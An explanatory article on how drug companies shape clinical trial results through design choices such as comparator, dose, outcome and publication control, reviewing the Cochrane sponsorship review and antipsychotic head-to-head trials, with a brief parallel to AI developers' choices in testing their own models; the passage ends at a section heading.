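# How drug companies shape trial results through design choices, and the matching choices in AI developers' tests of their own models

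## What a trial's sponsor decides

In a clinical trial, researchers give people a treatment and record what happens to them. Regulators use trials to decide whether a company may sell a new drug, and doctors use them to choose between drugs already on sale. Very often the company that makes the drug also pays for the trial. *The Funding Effect*, by the lawyer Duplechin, explains that manufacturers test new drugs and send the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does not test the drugs itself. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a company's phase 3 trial, the large, late kind that usually comes before approval.

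A trial's sponsor is the company or body that pays for the trial and usually controls its design, data and publication. A sponsor with a product to sell has a stake in the result. It can make a favorable result more likely without falsifying any data, through design choices, which are decisions about how to run or report a study. Medical researchers have documented such choices for decades. Companies that build AI models are now in a similar position because they test their own products, decide how the tests work and publish the scores.

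### From protocol to paper

A trial begins with a protocol, the written plan. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international standard for drug trials, makes the sponsor responsible for the quality of the design. The sponsor also selects the investigators, the doctors who treat the patients. It may hand the work to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for hire, but it keeps the final responsibility. Regulators and an ethics committee review the plan before the trial starts. In cancer research, industry often decides the protocol's exact wording or has a large part in it, according to the commentary *Conflict of interest in academic oncology*.

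*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 recent trials from leading medical journals, all fully paid for by industry and with at least one academic author. According to the trial papers, the sponsor took part in the design of 183 trials (92%), though Hopewell and colleagues, who cite the same study, put the figure at 173 (87%). Of the 80 lead academics who answered a survey, only 29 reported that academics had the final say on the design.

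Suppose, as an invented case, that a company has a new pill for migraine and plans to test it on 1,000 people.

A trial's sponsor decides whether to test for superiority or non-inferiority. Most trials test for superiority, meaning whether the new pill works better than the comparator, the treatment researchers measure it against. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether the pill is worse than the comparator by no more than a stated margin. If the data are consistent with anything from 8 percentage points worse to 4 points better, the pill passes with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 5. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. They classed 119 (18%) as non-inferiority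 or equivalence trials.

A company testing a migraine pill can compare it with a placebo (a dummy pill) or with a drug that patients already take. A pill that beats a placebo may still be worse than the existing drug. In Rasmussen and colleagues' sample of 200 trials, 94 used only a placebo or no added treatment, 79 used an active treatment, and 27 used both. Academics helped choose the comparator in most of the trials in the survey, and they sometimes got their way when the sponsor disagreed. One reported that the sponsor had not wanted a placebo group but gave way when the academics insisted on safety grounds. Ten respondents named a drug regulator as the main decision-maker on the comparator, the outcomes or the final design, so the sponsor does not always control these choices.

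When a trial compares a new drug with a rival, too low a dose of the rival makes the new drug look more effective, and too high a dose makes it look less toxic. Duplechin repeats both tactics from a list by David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency. Duplechin's firm represents consumers in lawsuits, so he is hardly neutral, but *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) gives much the same examples. The FDA's guidance on choosing control groups also has a section called "Fairness of Comparisons", which covers dose, patient population, and the selection and timing of endpoints (outcomes).

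The sponsor's protocol sets out which patients may join the trial. If the company excludes people over 65 and people with heart disease, it will probably see fewer side effects, but the trial's patients may not resemble the people who eventually take the drug. Duplechin claims that manufacturers avoid older patients even when testing drugs that mostly older people will use, though he gives no figures.

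Once patients have joined, two safeguards apply. Randomisation means assigning each patient's treatment by chance, usually with a computer. If 300 of the 1,000 patients have severe migraine, about 150 of them will end up in each group of 500. Traits that nobody measured also split roughly evenly. Blinding means keeping patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who got which treatment. If knowing they were taking a new drug led 5 extra patients in 100 to report relief, an unblinded trial would count those 5 as an effect of the drug. Giving both groups identical-looking capsules prevents this error.

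The sponsor chooses the **primary outcome**, the measure named in advance and used to judge whether the trial succeeded. Defining it fully means choosing what to measure, when to measure it, whether to use the final value or the change from the start, and how to combine patients' results into one figure. In a migraine trial, the company could count the people free of pain at two hours and report a risk ratio, which is the proportion in one group divided by the proportion in the other. If 200 of 500 people on the pill and 100 of 500 on placebo are free of pain, the risk ratio is 40% divided by 20%, or 2. The company could instead average the scores on a pain scale and report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' scores spread). A difference of 10 points with a standard deviation of 20 gives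 an effect size of 0.5.

Sponsors can have many outcome measures to choose from. Pearce and colleagues cite a survey of eczema research that found at least 13 named scales for severity, besides modified and unpublished ones. They also cite a count of 107 registered trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Only 58 measured survival, 10 had it as a primary outcome, and none compared treatments head to head. In the survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, sponsors helped choose the outcomes in most trials.

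The sponsor decides how long a trial lasts. The protocol has to state how long each person takes part and how long the researchers follow them afterwards. Researchers can measure pain two hours after a dose in a single migraine attack, but a harm that builds up over a year of weekly use takes a year to find, and a longer trial costs more. A company that stops at twelve weeks can miss that harm without falsifying any of the data it reports.

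Analysts decide which patients to count, how to treat missing data and which subgroups to examine. If they examine enough subgroups, one will show a striking result by chance alone. Pearce and colleagues cite a well-known example, the ISIS-1 trial, in which the benefit was four times greater in patients born under Scorpio. Hopewell and colleagues therefore want the trial's steering committee to approve the statistical plan before the dataset closes. Analysts also choose how to express a result. If a drug raises recovery from 25% to 30%, they can correctly report a relative improvement of 20% or an absolute improvement of 5 percentage points.

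Academics have the least control over data analysis. Sponsors took part in the analysis of 146 of the 200 trials (73%) that Rasmussen and colleagues studied, and academic authors in only 79 (40%). Of the 80 academics surveyed, 63 reported access to the whole dataset, but one of them said they could see all the data but not the database, and that every analysis ran on the sponsor's copy.

**Publication.** Kasenda and colleagues found 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement on publishing the results. Of these, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. The researchers merged the two rights because the wording was often too vague to separate, so the figure doesn't show how many companies could veto a manuscript. The protocols are also more than twenty years old. Of the 268 published trials with an agreement on file, 197 did not mention it in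 their papers. By April 2013 the researchers could find a full journal article for only 60% of the trials, and the share was the same whether a company or an investigator was formally in charge.

The company may also help write the paper. The oncology commentary describes medical writers, employed for industry trials, who give the lead investigator a first draft and the key conclusions. In the survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, 52 academics reported that academics alone had the final say on the manuscript, but 40 of those 52 papers had a company employee as an author.

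Most of these academics were content. Of the 80, 67 were still working with the company or would do so again, nine reported disagreements with the sponsor, and three reported a delay in publication. They mostly accepted the sponsor's part in these decisions as normal. One remarked that the company obviously has to agree to the design, since it pays. The survey does not suggest that companies routinely override scientists who object, but 60 per cent of those approached did not answer the questions, and academics on good terms with a sponsor may see less to complain of.

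### Fabrication, misreporting and design choice

A trial can mislead in different ways, which need different remedies. Fabrication means making up data, as when the migraine company invents fifty patients who recovered. Misreporting means falsely describing accurate data from real patients. Suppose the company named freedom from pain at two hours as its primary outcome, found no benefit, and then wrote a paper that presented a more flattering measure as the original primary outcome.

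A company can design a trial to favor its own drug without stating anything false. For example, it can make its pill look better by comparing it with half the usual dose of the existing drug, and still report that dose in the methods section. Duplechin quotes Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, who came to think that companies get the results they want "by asking the 'right' questions" rather than by fiddling the figures.

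An investigator can expose fabrication by checking the raw data, and misreporting by comparing the paper with the protocol. Neither check will reveal that a drug was given at half its usual dose, because the protocol, the data and the paper are all consistent. To notice the problem, a reader has to know what dose doctors normally prescribe. The line between misreporting and biased design is not always clear. A paper that reports a drug's benefit only in relative terms, which make it look larger, is accurate but likely to mislead, and a company that publishes its good trials and withholds the bad ones may publish nothing false.

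This is also why a trial whose comparison favors the sponsor's drug can pass a risk-of-bias assessment, the checklist reviewers use to rate a trial's internal method. The reviewer checks whether patients were assigned to groups at random, whether patients and assessors were unaware of the treatment, and whether many people dropped out. The half-dose migraine trial earns a high mark because the computer allocated patients properly, the capsules matched, and nearly everyone finished. It deserves that mark on those criteria, and the new pill did beat that dose of the old one. But the assessment only establishes that the company ran the comparison fairly, not that it was the right comparison for a doctor choosing a treatment.

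Pearce and colleagues report that industry trials do at least as well as other trials on such checklists, but that the checklists do not typically capture the choice of comparator, dose, duration or outcome. The Cochrane review of industry sponsorship also found that checklist ratings do not explain the sponsors' advantage. Pearce and colleagues nonetheless warn against overgeneralising about industry bias, and cite trials of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) as a counterexample.

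### What a trial report must now say about the sponsor

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a list of the items that every report of a randomised trial should contain, and many medical journals endorse it. The 2025 version has 30 items. Under item 5a, authors should report the sources of funding and the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial. Hopewell and colleagues add in their guidance on the item that authors should disclose whether the funder controlled the final decision on any of these, and describe any steps to limit its influence. If the funder had no direct involvement, they should state that.

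Earlier papers fell well short of this. In a review of 200 trials published in 2015, cited by Hopewell and colleagues, 178 had a funding statement, but half did not report what the funder did. Among 54 trials that declared only non-profit funding, 26 had undisclosed money from a for-profit organisation. There is some evidence that the funder's role affects results more than its money does. In a review of eight studies, industry-funded trials exaggerated treatment effects by 5% on average, though the margin of error (−6% to 15%) includes no exaggeration. For trials with a high risk of influence by the funder, the average was 12%, with a margin of error of 3% to 19%.

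Other items cover the design choices themselves. Authors should justify the comparator, state whether the trial tests superiority or non-inferiority, define the primary outcome, including when it is measured, and list important changes made after the start. But these items only call for disclosure. Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT is not a tool for judging quality, so the half-dose trial could comply with all 30 items. Disclosure also depends on the people who write it. Rasmussen and colleagues learned that the papers for 17 of the 80 trials in their survey had not properly reported the involvement of company or contract-research staff.

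AI developers make similar decisions when they test their own models. They choose which benchmarks to run, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also choose the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and collects its answers. They decide how to do elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. They publish many of the results in a system card, a report that comes out with the model and describes its tests and safeguards, and they choose which rival models to include in the table of results.

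## The Cochrane review of industry sponsorship and trial results

It is hard to tell from one trial whether its sponsor biased the result. A new pill that beats an old one may be better, or it may have been compared with a weak alternative. Researchers therefore gather a few hundred trials, sort them by who paid, and count how often the results in each group favour the drug under test. This is a form of meta-research, which takes other studies as its data. According to Sergio Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

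For a summary, later researchers usually cite Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017). Cochrane is an international organisation that prepares systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the studies on a question and assess them by a fixed method.

### How Lundh and colleagues built the review

Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers rather than individual trials, and 27 of the papers were new since the previous version of the review. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000.

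Some of the people who wrote the 2017 review had also worked on earlier versions. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), by Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, covered 30 studies. The 2012 Cochrane version covered 48 papers, found through database searches spanning 1948 to 2010, according to a UCSF press release, *Industry Funding Changes Study Results, Research Shows* (2012). Accounts of the 2012 version's main result differ. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a digest for American family doctors, gives a risk ratio of 1.24, from 14 papers covering 1,588 studies. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, cites 1.32. The 2017 figure of 1.27 is between these, so the new papers changed the result little.

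Lundh and colleagues count a study as industry-sponsored if the manufacturer ran it or paid for all or part of it. This groups trials run entirely by a company with academic trials that received some company money. An eight-study review cited by Hopewell and colleagues suggests that control matters more than money. If so, grouping these trials together probably understates the effect of a sponsor that controls the trial.

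The review distinguishes a trial's numerical results from what its authors conclude about them. Researchers who compare trials by funding set their own rules for what counts as favourable in each. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) counted a result as favourable if it was statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance if the two drugs were equal) and favoured the test drug. If a trial had several primary outcomes, at least one had to favour the test drug and none could favour the comparison drug. A successful non-inferiority trial also counted as favourable. They counted a conclusion as favourable only if the trial's authors preferred the test drug. The second of their two coders judged results and conclusions without knowing who had funded the trial.

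The review pools risk ratios that count trials rather than patients. In an invented example, one paper covers 100 cancer trials, in which 45 of 60 industry trials (75%) and 24 of 40 others (60%) favour the test drug, a ratio of 1.25. Another covers 30 trials of eye drops, in which 9 of 10 industry trials (90%) and 12 of 20 others (60%) favour the test drug, a ratio of 1.5. A reviewer averages the two ratios, giving more weight to the cancer paper because it holds more information. Because each ratio compares trials within one field, the pooled figure would not rise just because companies did most of their work in fields where nearly every trial succeeds.

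### What they found

The ratios below compare industry studies with the rest. The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and the grade is the reviewers' rating of how far to trust the ratio. The reviewers graded only the first three ratios in their summary.

| Comparison | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
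| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 | – |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | – |

If 50 of every 100 trials without industry sponsorship favour the test drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 industry trials do, or 14 more, with an interval from about 58 to 69. The difference depends on the baseline, which varies between fields. At a baseline of 70 the industry figure would be 89, but at 80 it would be more than 100, so the ratio can't hold at every baseline.

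The figure is based on how many trials favored the drug, regardless of the size of the effect, so it also does not mean that sponsored drugs look 27% more effective. A slight shift in the measured effect can be enough to make a trial's result statistically significant. Nineteen papers examined the size of the effect, but Lundh and colleagues could not pool them because the papers reported their data differently and their findings varied.

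The four papers on harms were too few to show whether industry trials report favourable harms results more or less often than other trials. Lundh and colleagues describe the results as "similar" in the two groups, but the confidence interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is consistent with anything from about a third less often to almost three times as often.

The ratio of 0.83 compares how often conclusions fit the results in industry-sponsored papers and in other papers. If 90 of 100 papers without industry sponsorship drew conclusions that fit their results, about 75 of 100 industry papers would. This estimate rests on six papers, and the top of its confidence interval is close to 1, which would mean no difference. But a good drug can't easily explain why a paper's conclusions don't fit its results.

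### What the checklists rule out

Lundh and colleagues infer that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results through an industry bias that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain. If sloppy methods produced those results, industry trials would score worse on the assessments. The reviewers found no difference between industry and other trials in generating the random sequence, hiding the next assignment from the doctor enrolling a patient, loss of patients, or selective reporting of outcomes, and industry trials scored better on blinding.

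Better blinding should, if anything, have reduced the number of favorable results in company-sponsored trials. Among the trials comparing one statin with another in the study by Bero and colleagues, the odds of a significant result for the test drug were about 70% lower where blinding was adequate. So the gap between company-sponsored and other trials might be somewhat wider if both groups were blinded equally well.

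This is a stronger argument against sloppiness as the cause than it is for bias. Apart from the checklist items, the possible explanations include the comparator, the dose, the choice of outcome and the trials that a company never published, but also the quality of the drug. Sismondo observes in *Epistemic Corruption* that researchers in this field often treat industry funding as if it were a medical intervention whose effects they can measure. Drug trials assign the intervention at random, but companies choose which drugs to test, so "leads to" is a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support.

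### Foreseeable results

One rival explanation is that companies run trials whose results they can predict. It starts from the ethical rule that doctors should randomly assign patients to treatments only when experts are uncertain which is better, a state known as equipoise, which Pearce and colleagues describe. Otherwise, doctors would knowingly give half the patients the worse option.

Benjamin Djulbegovic, a cancer researcher, and his colleagues predicted from the rule that new treatments should do better than standard ones about as often as they do worse, provided that researchers only run trials when the outcome is really uncertain and that expert opinion is not systematically mistaken. If new drugs nearly always do better in a certain kind of trial, somebody could have foreseen the results. The team examined 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma. According to Pearce and colleagues,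 the new therapy did better than standard treatment in 53% of trials with a non-profit sponsor and 74% of those with a for-profit sponsor.

The non-profit figure is close to the prediction, and the for-profit figure is well above it. But equipoise need not mean even odds. An oncologist who gives a new drug a 65% chance of being better is still uncertain, and in a field of such oncologists, new drugs would win about 65% of the time. Equipoise also refers to uncertainty among experts as a group, and a company may know more than they do because it has private data from its earlier trials. A 74% success rate could therefore mean that a company weakened the standard treatment or just that it was well informed.

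Fries and Krishnan found a more extreme pattern in 45 abstracts of industry-sponsored randomised trials from American College of Rheumatology meetings. According to Pearce and colleagues, every one favoured the sponsor's drug. If each trial had a 50% chance of favouring the sponsor's drug, the chance of all 45 doing so would be about 1 in 35 trillion. Even if each had an 85% chance, it would be about 1 in 1,500. Sponsors' ability to foresee results therefore probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. Companies or their investigators choose which abstracts to submit to a meeting, and they may have held back the disappointing trials.

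### Better drugs or easier comparisons

*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) gives the most innocent explanation for a high success rate, that companies pay for trials only of the drugs most likely to succeed. A large trial costs millions, and a company that keeps funding failed drugs will go out of business. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that of every 10,000 compounds discovered, five enter randomised trials and one reaches the market. A publicly funded researcher, by contrast, may test an old drug for a new use because nobody knows whether it works.

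Some evidence fits this explanation. In *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*, Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013) looked at 228 registered drug trials for six psychiatric and neurological conditions in children. Of the 84 drugs in those trials, 61 (73%) had been studied only in industry-funded trials or only in non-industry trials. If the two kinds of sponsor mostly study different drugs, a difference in how often their trials have favorable results may come from the drugs.

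But the two kinds of sponsor also differ in what they compare the drugs with. Dunn and colleagues found an active comparator, meaning another drug, in 12 of 152 trials with industry funding (8%) and 13 of 76 without it (17%). For autism, a placebo was a sensible comparator to start with because there was little evidence that any medication worked. But doctors already had many drugs for epilepsy, and only 2 of the 38 trials for seizure disorders tested one drug against another.

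The study by Gazendam and colleagues covers 157 trials of biologics, drugs that come from living organisms, published in three leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020. Among the trials they could classify, 94 of 110 with industry funding (85%) had a significant primary outcome, compared with 16 of 24 without it (67%). The ratio of 1.28 is almost the same as Cochrane's, though the comparison group had only 24 trials. Industry trials also more often used a placebo or no comparator. The paper's text gives the shares as 78% for industry trials and 49% for the others, but its table lists 79 of 116 industry trials, or 68%.

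If easier comparators explained the whole difference, it should disappear when the comparators are alike. Gazendam and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference within either type of comparator. Among trials with an active comparator, 85% of industry trials and 71% of the others were positive. Among those with a placebo or nothing, the figures were 89% and 80%. This is weak support for the comparator explanation, because industry trials were still ahead in both groups and the paper calls the analysis speculative. The figures are also inconsistent, since 71% and 80% cannot average to the 67% reported for all non-industry trials.

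In practice, the effects of a good drug and an easy comparator are hard to separate. A company that expects its drug to beat a placebo, and runs that trial, is both backing a good drug and choosing an easy comparison. Regulators may even want that trial. But it doesn't help a doctor who already has three working drugs and needs to know whether the fourth is better.

Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl studied 546 registered trials of five classes of drug. Pearce and colleagues report that outcomes were favourable in 85% of the trials with an industry sponsor, 72% of those with a non-profit sponsor and 50% of those with a government sponsor. Among the non-profit trials, 85% of those with an industry contribution were favourable, the same rate as for industry-sponsored trials, compared with 62% of those without one. This difference could arise because a company's involvement changes how a charity or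 university designs its trial, or because companies contribute to trials they expect to go well, and the percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What happens when both sides are companies

Trials between two rival products offer a better test. If companies merely back better drugs, the better of two statins should win no matter which maker pays for the trial. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, and her colleagues examined this in 192 published trials that compared a statin with another statin or with a different kind of drug. They treated the statin as the test drug, or the newer one if both drugs were statins.

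Industry funded 95 of these trials. Bero and colleagues compared those funded by the test drug's maker with those funded by other companies. The odds of a favourable result were about 20 times as high when the test drug's maker paid (odds ratio 20.16, interval 4.37 to 92.98). For favourable conclusions, the odds ratio was 34.55 (interval 7.09 to 168.4).

Odds ratios look more dramatic than risk ratios. If the test drug wins 20% of the trials that other companies fund, its odds of winning are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 20.16 gives about 5 to 1, or a win in 83% of trials, which is roughly four times as often rather than twenty. Using the ends of the interval instead gives 52% and 96%, so the estimate is very imprecise, but even the low end is a large difference.

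This is harder to explain by companies simply backing better drugs, though it does not rule that out. The statistical adjustment covered features such as blinding and sample size, but not which two drugs each trial compared. The maker of a strong new statin has good reason to fund a trial against a weak old one, which the older drug's maker would rather avoid. Sponsors could then get favorable results in most of their trials through their choice of comparison drug, without using unfair doses. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare trials of the same two drugs with different sponsors, as Heres and colleagues did with antipsychotics and the economist Tamar Oostrom later did with psychiatric drugs more widely.

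In the full sample of 192 trials, Bero and colleagues found no clear difference between industry-funded trials and the rest. The odds of a favourable result were if anything higher in the rest (odds ratio 1.49, interval 0.75 to 3.0), a group that included 70 trials whose papers disclosed no funding source. Some industry trials were funded by the test drug's maker and others by its competitor, and their effects on the overall result partly cancel out. Pearce and colleagues warn against overgeneralising about industry bias from statin trials, and they have a point if "industry" means all companies taken together, but a doctor reading a single trial should still ask which company funded it.

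The same cancelling-out could affect any study that sorts trials only into industry and non-industry, including the Cochrane papers. It should matter less where most industry trials use a placebo, because no company sponsors a trial to favour the placebo.

### Studies since the review

In August 2026, Cochrane still listed the 2017 version of the review as current. That version's searches ended in 2015, so newer evidence has to come from separate studies, most of which cover only one field.

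*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues, 2024) examined 82 recent trials of monoclonal antibodies, a type of biologic. All had industry funding, so the study can compare degrees of sponsor control but not sponsored trials with independent ones. The conclusion favoured the drug in 47 of the 58 trials (81%) where the sponsor held the rights to the data and to publication, and in 14 of the 22 (64%) where it did not. The risk ratio of 1.27 happens to match Cochrane's, but its interval, 0.91 to 1.79, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

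The contrast was clearer in how the conclusions were written. When the sponsor held those rights, 26% of conclusions addressed the need for further studies, compared with 68% when it did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Only 11 of the 82 conclusions acknowledged any uncertainty in the estimates. This fits Cochrane's finding that industry papers' conclusions match their results less well, though a lack of caution is not quite the same as a mismatch.

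In the newest study, Rufato and colleagues collected 430 trials of painkillers and other drugs after wisdom tooth removal, a standard setting for testing pain drugs. They found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results (p = 0.241), and concluded that industry-funded and unsponsored studies provide "comparably reliable evidence".

Their counts do not support so firm a conclusion. Of the sponsored trials, 111 of 127 (87%) had a statistically significant result, compared with 76 of 98 unsponsored ones (78%). The risk ratio is 1.13, and its 95% interval, roughly 0.99 to 1.28, only just includes both no difference and Cochrane's 1.27. The published test gave a less striking result because it compared four groups instead of two. One group was the 182 trials (42%) that did not report whether they had a sponsor, though some surely had one.

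A significant difference would not have proved bias in these trials either. The median sponsored trial had 199 patients and the median unsponsored one had 60, and a larger trial is more likely to detect a real effect. Sponsored trials also included a placebo comparison far more often (113 of 128, against 57 of 98), and a placebo is easier to beat than another drug. Given these advantages, it is a little surprising that sponsored trials did not have a larger lead in positive results. One possible reason is that 78% of the unsponsored trials were already positive, which left little room for a higher rate.

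Results in surgery are mixed too. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies across surgical disciplines. Five found a significant association with sponsorship, and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

If the true difference is about the size that Lundh and colleagues estimated, we should expect a mix of positive and null findings. A researcher needs roughly 200 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 64 favourable trials per hundred. The biologics study had 24 in its smaller group and the wisdom-tooth study had 98. Studies of that size will often miss a real difference, and those that reach significance will tend to overstate it.

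## Dose, titration and margins in head-to-head antipsychotic trials

Many schizophrenia trials compare the same two drugs but have different sponsors. In the 1990s companies introduced a second generation of antipsychotics, which cause fewer movement problems than the older drugs, and then began testing them against one another.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of head-to-head antipsychotic trials from journals and conferences. In 32 of them, the maker of one of the drugs had paid for all or part of the trial. Two of the 32 had no abstract, which left 30 to rate. The researchers replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and the doses with an "x". A psychiatrist and an internist who did not know who had funded the trials then scored each abstract from 1 to 6 by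 which drug it favoured.

Both doctors judged that 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug, and they agreed on the direction every time. Peer review seemed to make no difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also favoured the sponsor's drug. But the scale had no neutral point, so an abstract that described the two drugs as about equal still got a 3 or a 4, depending on which drug it presented more favourably. The 27 were therefore not all clear wins for the sponsor's drug, and the figure partly measures how abstracts describe close results.

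### Olanzapine against risperidone

Eli Lilly makes olanzapine (Zyprexa) and Janssen makes risperidone (Risperdal). According to a *Washington Post* article, *Comparison of Schizophrenia Drugs Often Favors Firm Funding Study* (Vedantam, 2006), all five trials of this pair that Lilly funded favoured olanzapine, and three of the four that Janssen funded favoured risperidone. Unless the trials addressed different questions, at least three of the nine favoured the wrong drug. Heres and colleagues classified 21 reports in this way, covering several pairs of drugs, and 18 favoured the sponsor's product.

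Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch* describes how Lilly's and Janssen's first large trials came about. Lilly presented its results at a conference in 1996. Janssen criticised them in a press statement the next day and then announced its own trial.

| | Lilly's trial | Janssen's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 28 weeks | 8 weeks at first |
| Risperidone, permitted daily dose | 4–12 mg | 2–6 mg |
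| Risperidone, average daily dose | 7.2 mg | 4.8 mg |
| Olanzapine, permitted daily dose | 10–20 mg | 5–20 mg |
| Efficacy measures with no difference | 21 of 25 | 33 of 37 |
| Drug the abstract favoured | Olanzapine | Risperidone |

Janssen complained that American doctors were then prescribing an average of about 4.7 mg of risperidone a day, so Lilly's data "lack clinical relevance". Lilly replied that its dose range matched the FDA-approved label, and that its average dose of 7.2 mg was comparable to those in several of the trials that had established risperidone's efficacy for the American market. This was a reasonable defence at the time.

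The counts of efficacy measures come from *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter responding to Heres and colleagues. In each trial the two drugs differed on only four measures, and in Janssen's trial they did not differ on the primary outcomes. If the drugs were identical and the measures independent, chance would produce one or two significant differences in each trial. Both companies therefore had a near-tie with a few scattered differences, and each wrote its abstract about the differences that favored its own drug. A company can use this kind of selective emphasis even when the doses are fair.

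The dose may have mattered more for side effects. Lilly's researchers reported more movement problems on risperidone than on olanzapine, and more use of medicines to treat them. In Janssen's trial, which used lower doses of risperidone, rates of movement problems were low on both drugs, but patients on olanzapine gained more weight.

### Doses that a rival chooses

Studies in the mid-1990s found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without helping more. Heres and colleagues accept that the planners of the earliest trials presumably did not have this evidence, but later trials still let doctors go up to 10 or even 12 mg. Janssen used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, and its competitors consistently used more. The minimum dose also matters, because when a patient has side effects, a doctor can't go below 4 mg if that is the trial's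 minimum.

With olanzapine, makers of rival drugs could instead set the dose too low. Several trials capped it at 15 mg a day, which ruled out the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues consider the most effective.

Clozapine is an older drug that doctors reserve for patients other drugs haven't helped. It had worked well in such patients at 600 or even 900 mg a day, but in several of the company-funded trials the average dose was below 400 mg. One of these, *Risperidone Versus Clozapine in Treatment-Resistant Chronic Schizophrenia*, followed 86 inpatients for eight weeks. Doctors raised clozapine to 300 mg in the first week, held it there for a week and then adjusted it for each patient. The final average doses were 291 mg of clozapine and 6.4 mg of risperidone.

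The company was not clearly to blame for the low doses of clozapine. The protocol allowed up to 600 mg, and the manufacturers had agreed on the doses of both drugs. The treating doctors could have prescribed more but mostly didn't. One remedy that Heres and colleagues propose is to ask the rival company to suggest the dose of its own drug. That would prevent the most obvious abuses, but this case suggests that patients might still end up on a low dose.

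The right dose can also depend on who is in the trial. Amisulpride works at 50 to 300 mg a day for negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as apathy and withdrawal, but patients with marked positive symptoms, such as hallucinations, need 400 to 800 mg. Ziprasidone's maker sponsored a trial comparing its drug with amisulpride, given at 100 to 200 mg a day. To join, patients had to score at least six points higher for negative than for positive symptoms, but someone who met that rule could still have serious hallucinations. The published report left out the positive symptoms.

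### Titration and entry criteria

Titration means raising a dose in steps until it reaches the intended level. Risperidone and clozapine require it, while olanzapine does not. If a drug takes two weeks to reach its full dose, patients spend 75% of an eight-week trial on that dose, compared with 93% of a 28-week trial. A short trial therefore favours a drug that needs no titration. Raising the dose faster would reduce this advantage but can cause side effects.

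Lilly and Janssen also differed in how they started the two drugs. In Lilly's trial, patients on olanzapine began on 15 mg, while those on risperidone were taking 6 mg by the third day, already more than the American average. In Janssen's trial, patients on risperidone began on 2 mg and took no more than 4 mg in the first week, while those on olanzapine began on 10 mg and could not be given 20 mg until the third week. Each company's schedule suited its own drug, though either company could have defended its choice as cautious or realistic.

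Entry criteria can favour a newer drug less visibly, by admitting people whom the older drug has already failed to help. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when researchers tested several newer antipsychotics against it, so some participants had probably already taken it without success. The researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded these people.

Suppose two drugs are equally good, and each helps half of the patients who have tried neither. In a new trial, 30 of every 100 patients have already failed on the older drug. Of these, 10% respond if they take it again, and 30% respond to the newer drug. The older drug then helps 38 of every 100 patients (35 who had tried neither drug and 3 who had failed on the older one), while the newer drug helps 44 (35 and 9). Randomisation can't prevent this, because it puts equal numbers of the previously treated patients in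 both groups, and they are at a disadvantage only in the group that gets the older drug. A trial can easily avoid the problem by excluding people whom the doctors know to be unresponsive to either drug, as Janssen did in its trial against olanzapine.

A 52-week trial of ziprasidone against risperidone combined several of the choices that Heres and colleagues criticise. It excluded the 4 mg dose of risperidone, which was probably the best one. Only patients who responded in the first weeks continued into the long follow-up, so the later results came from a selected group. The trial also used a generous non-inferiority margin.

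### Working out a non-inferiority margin

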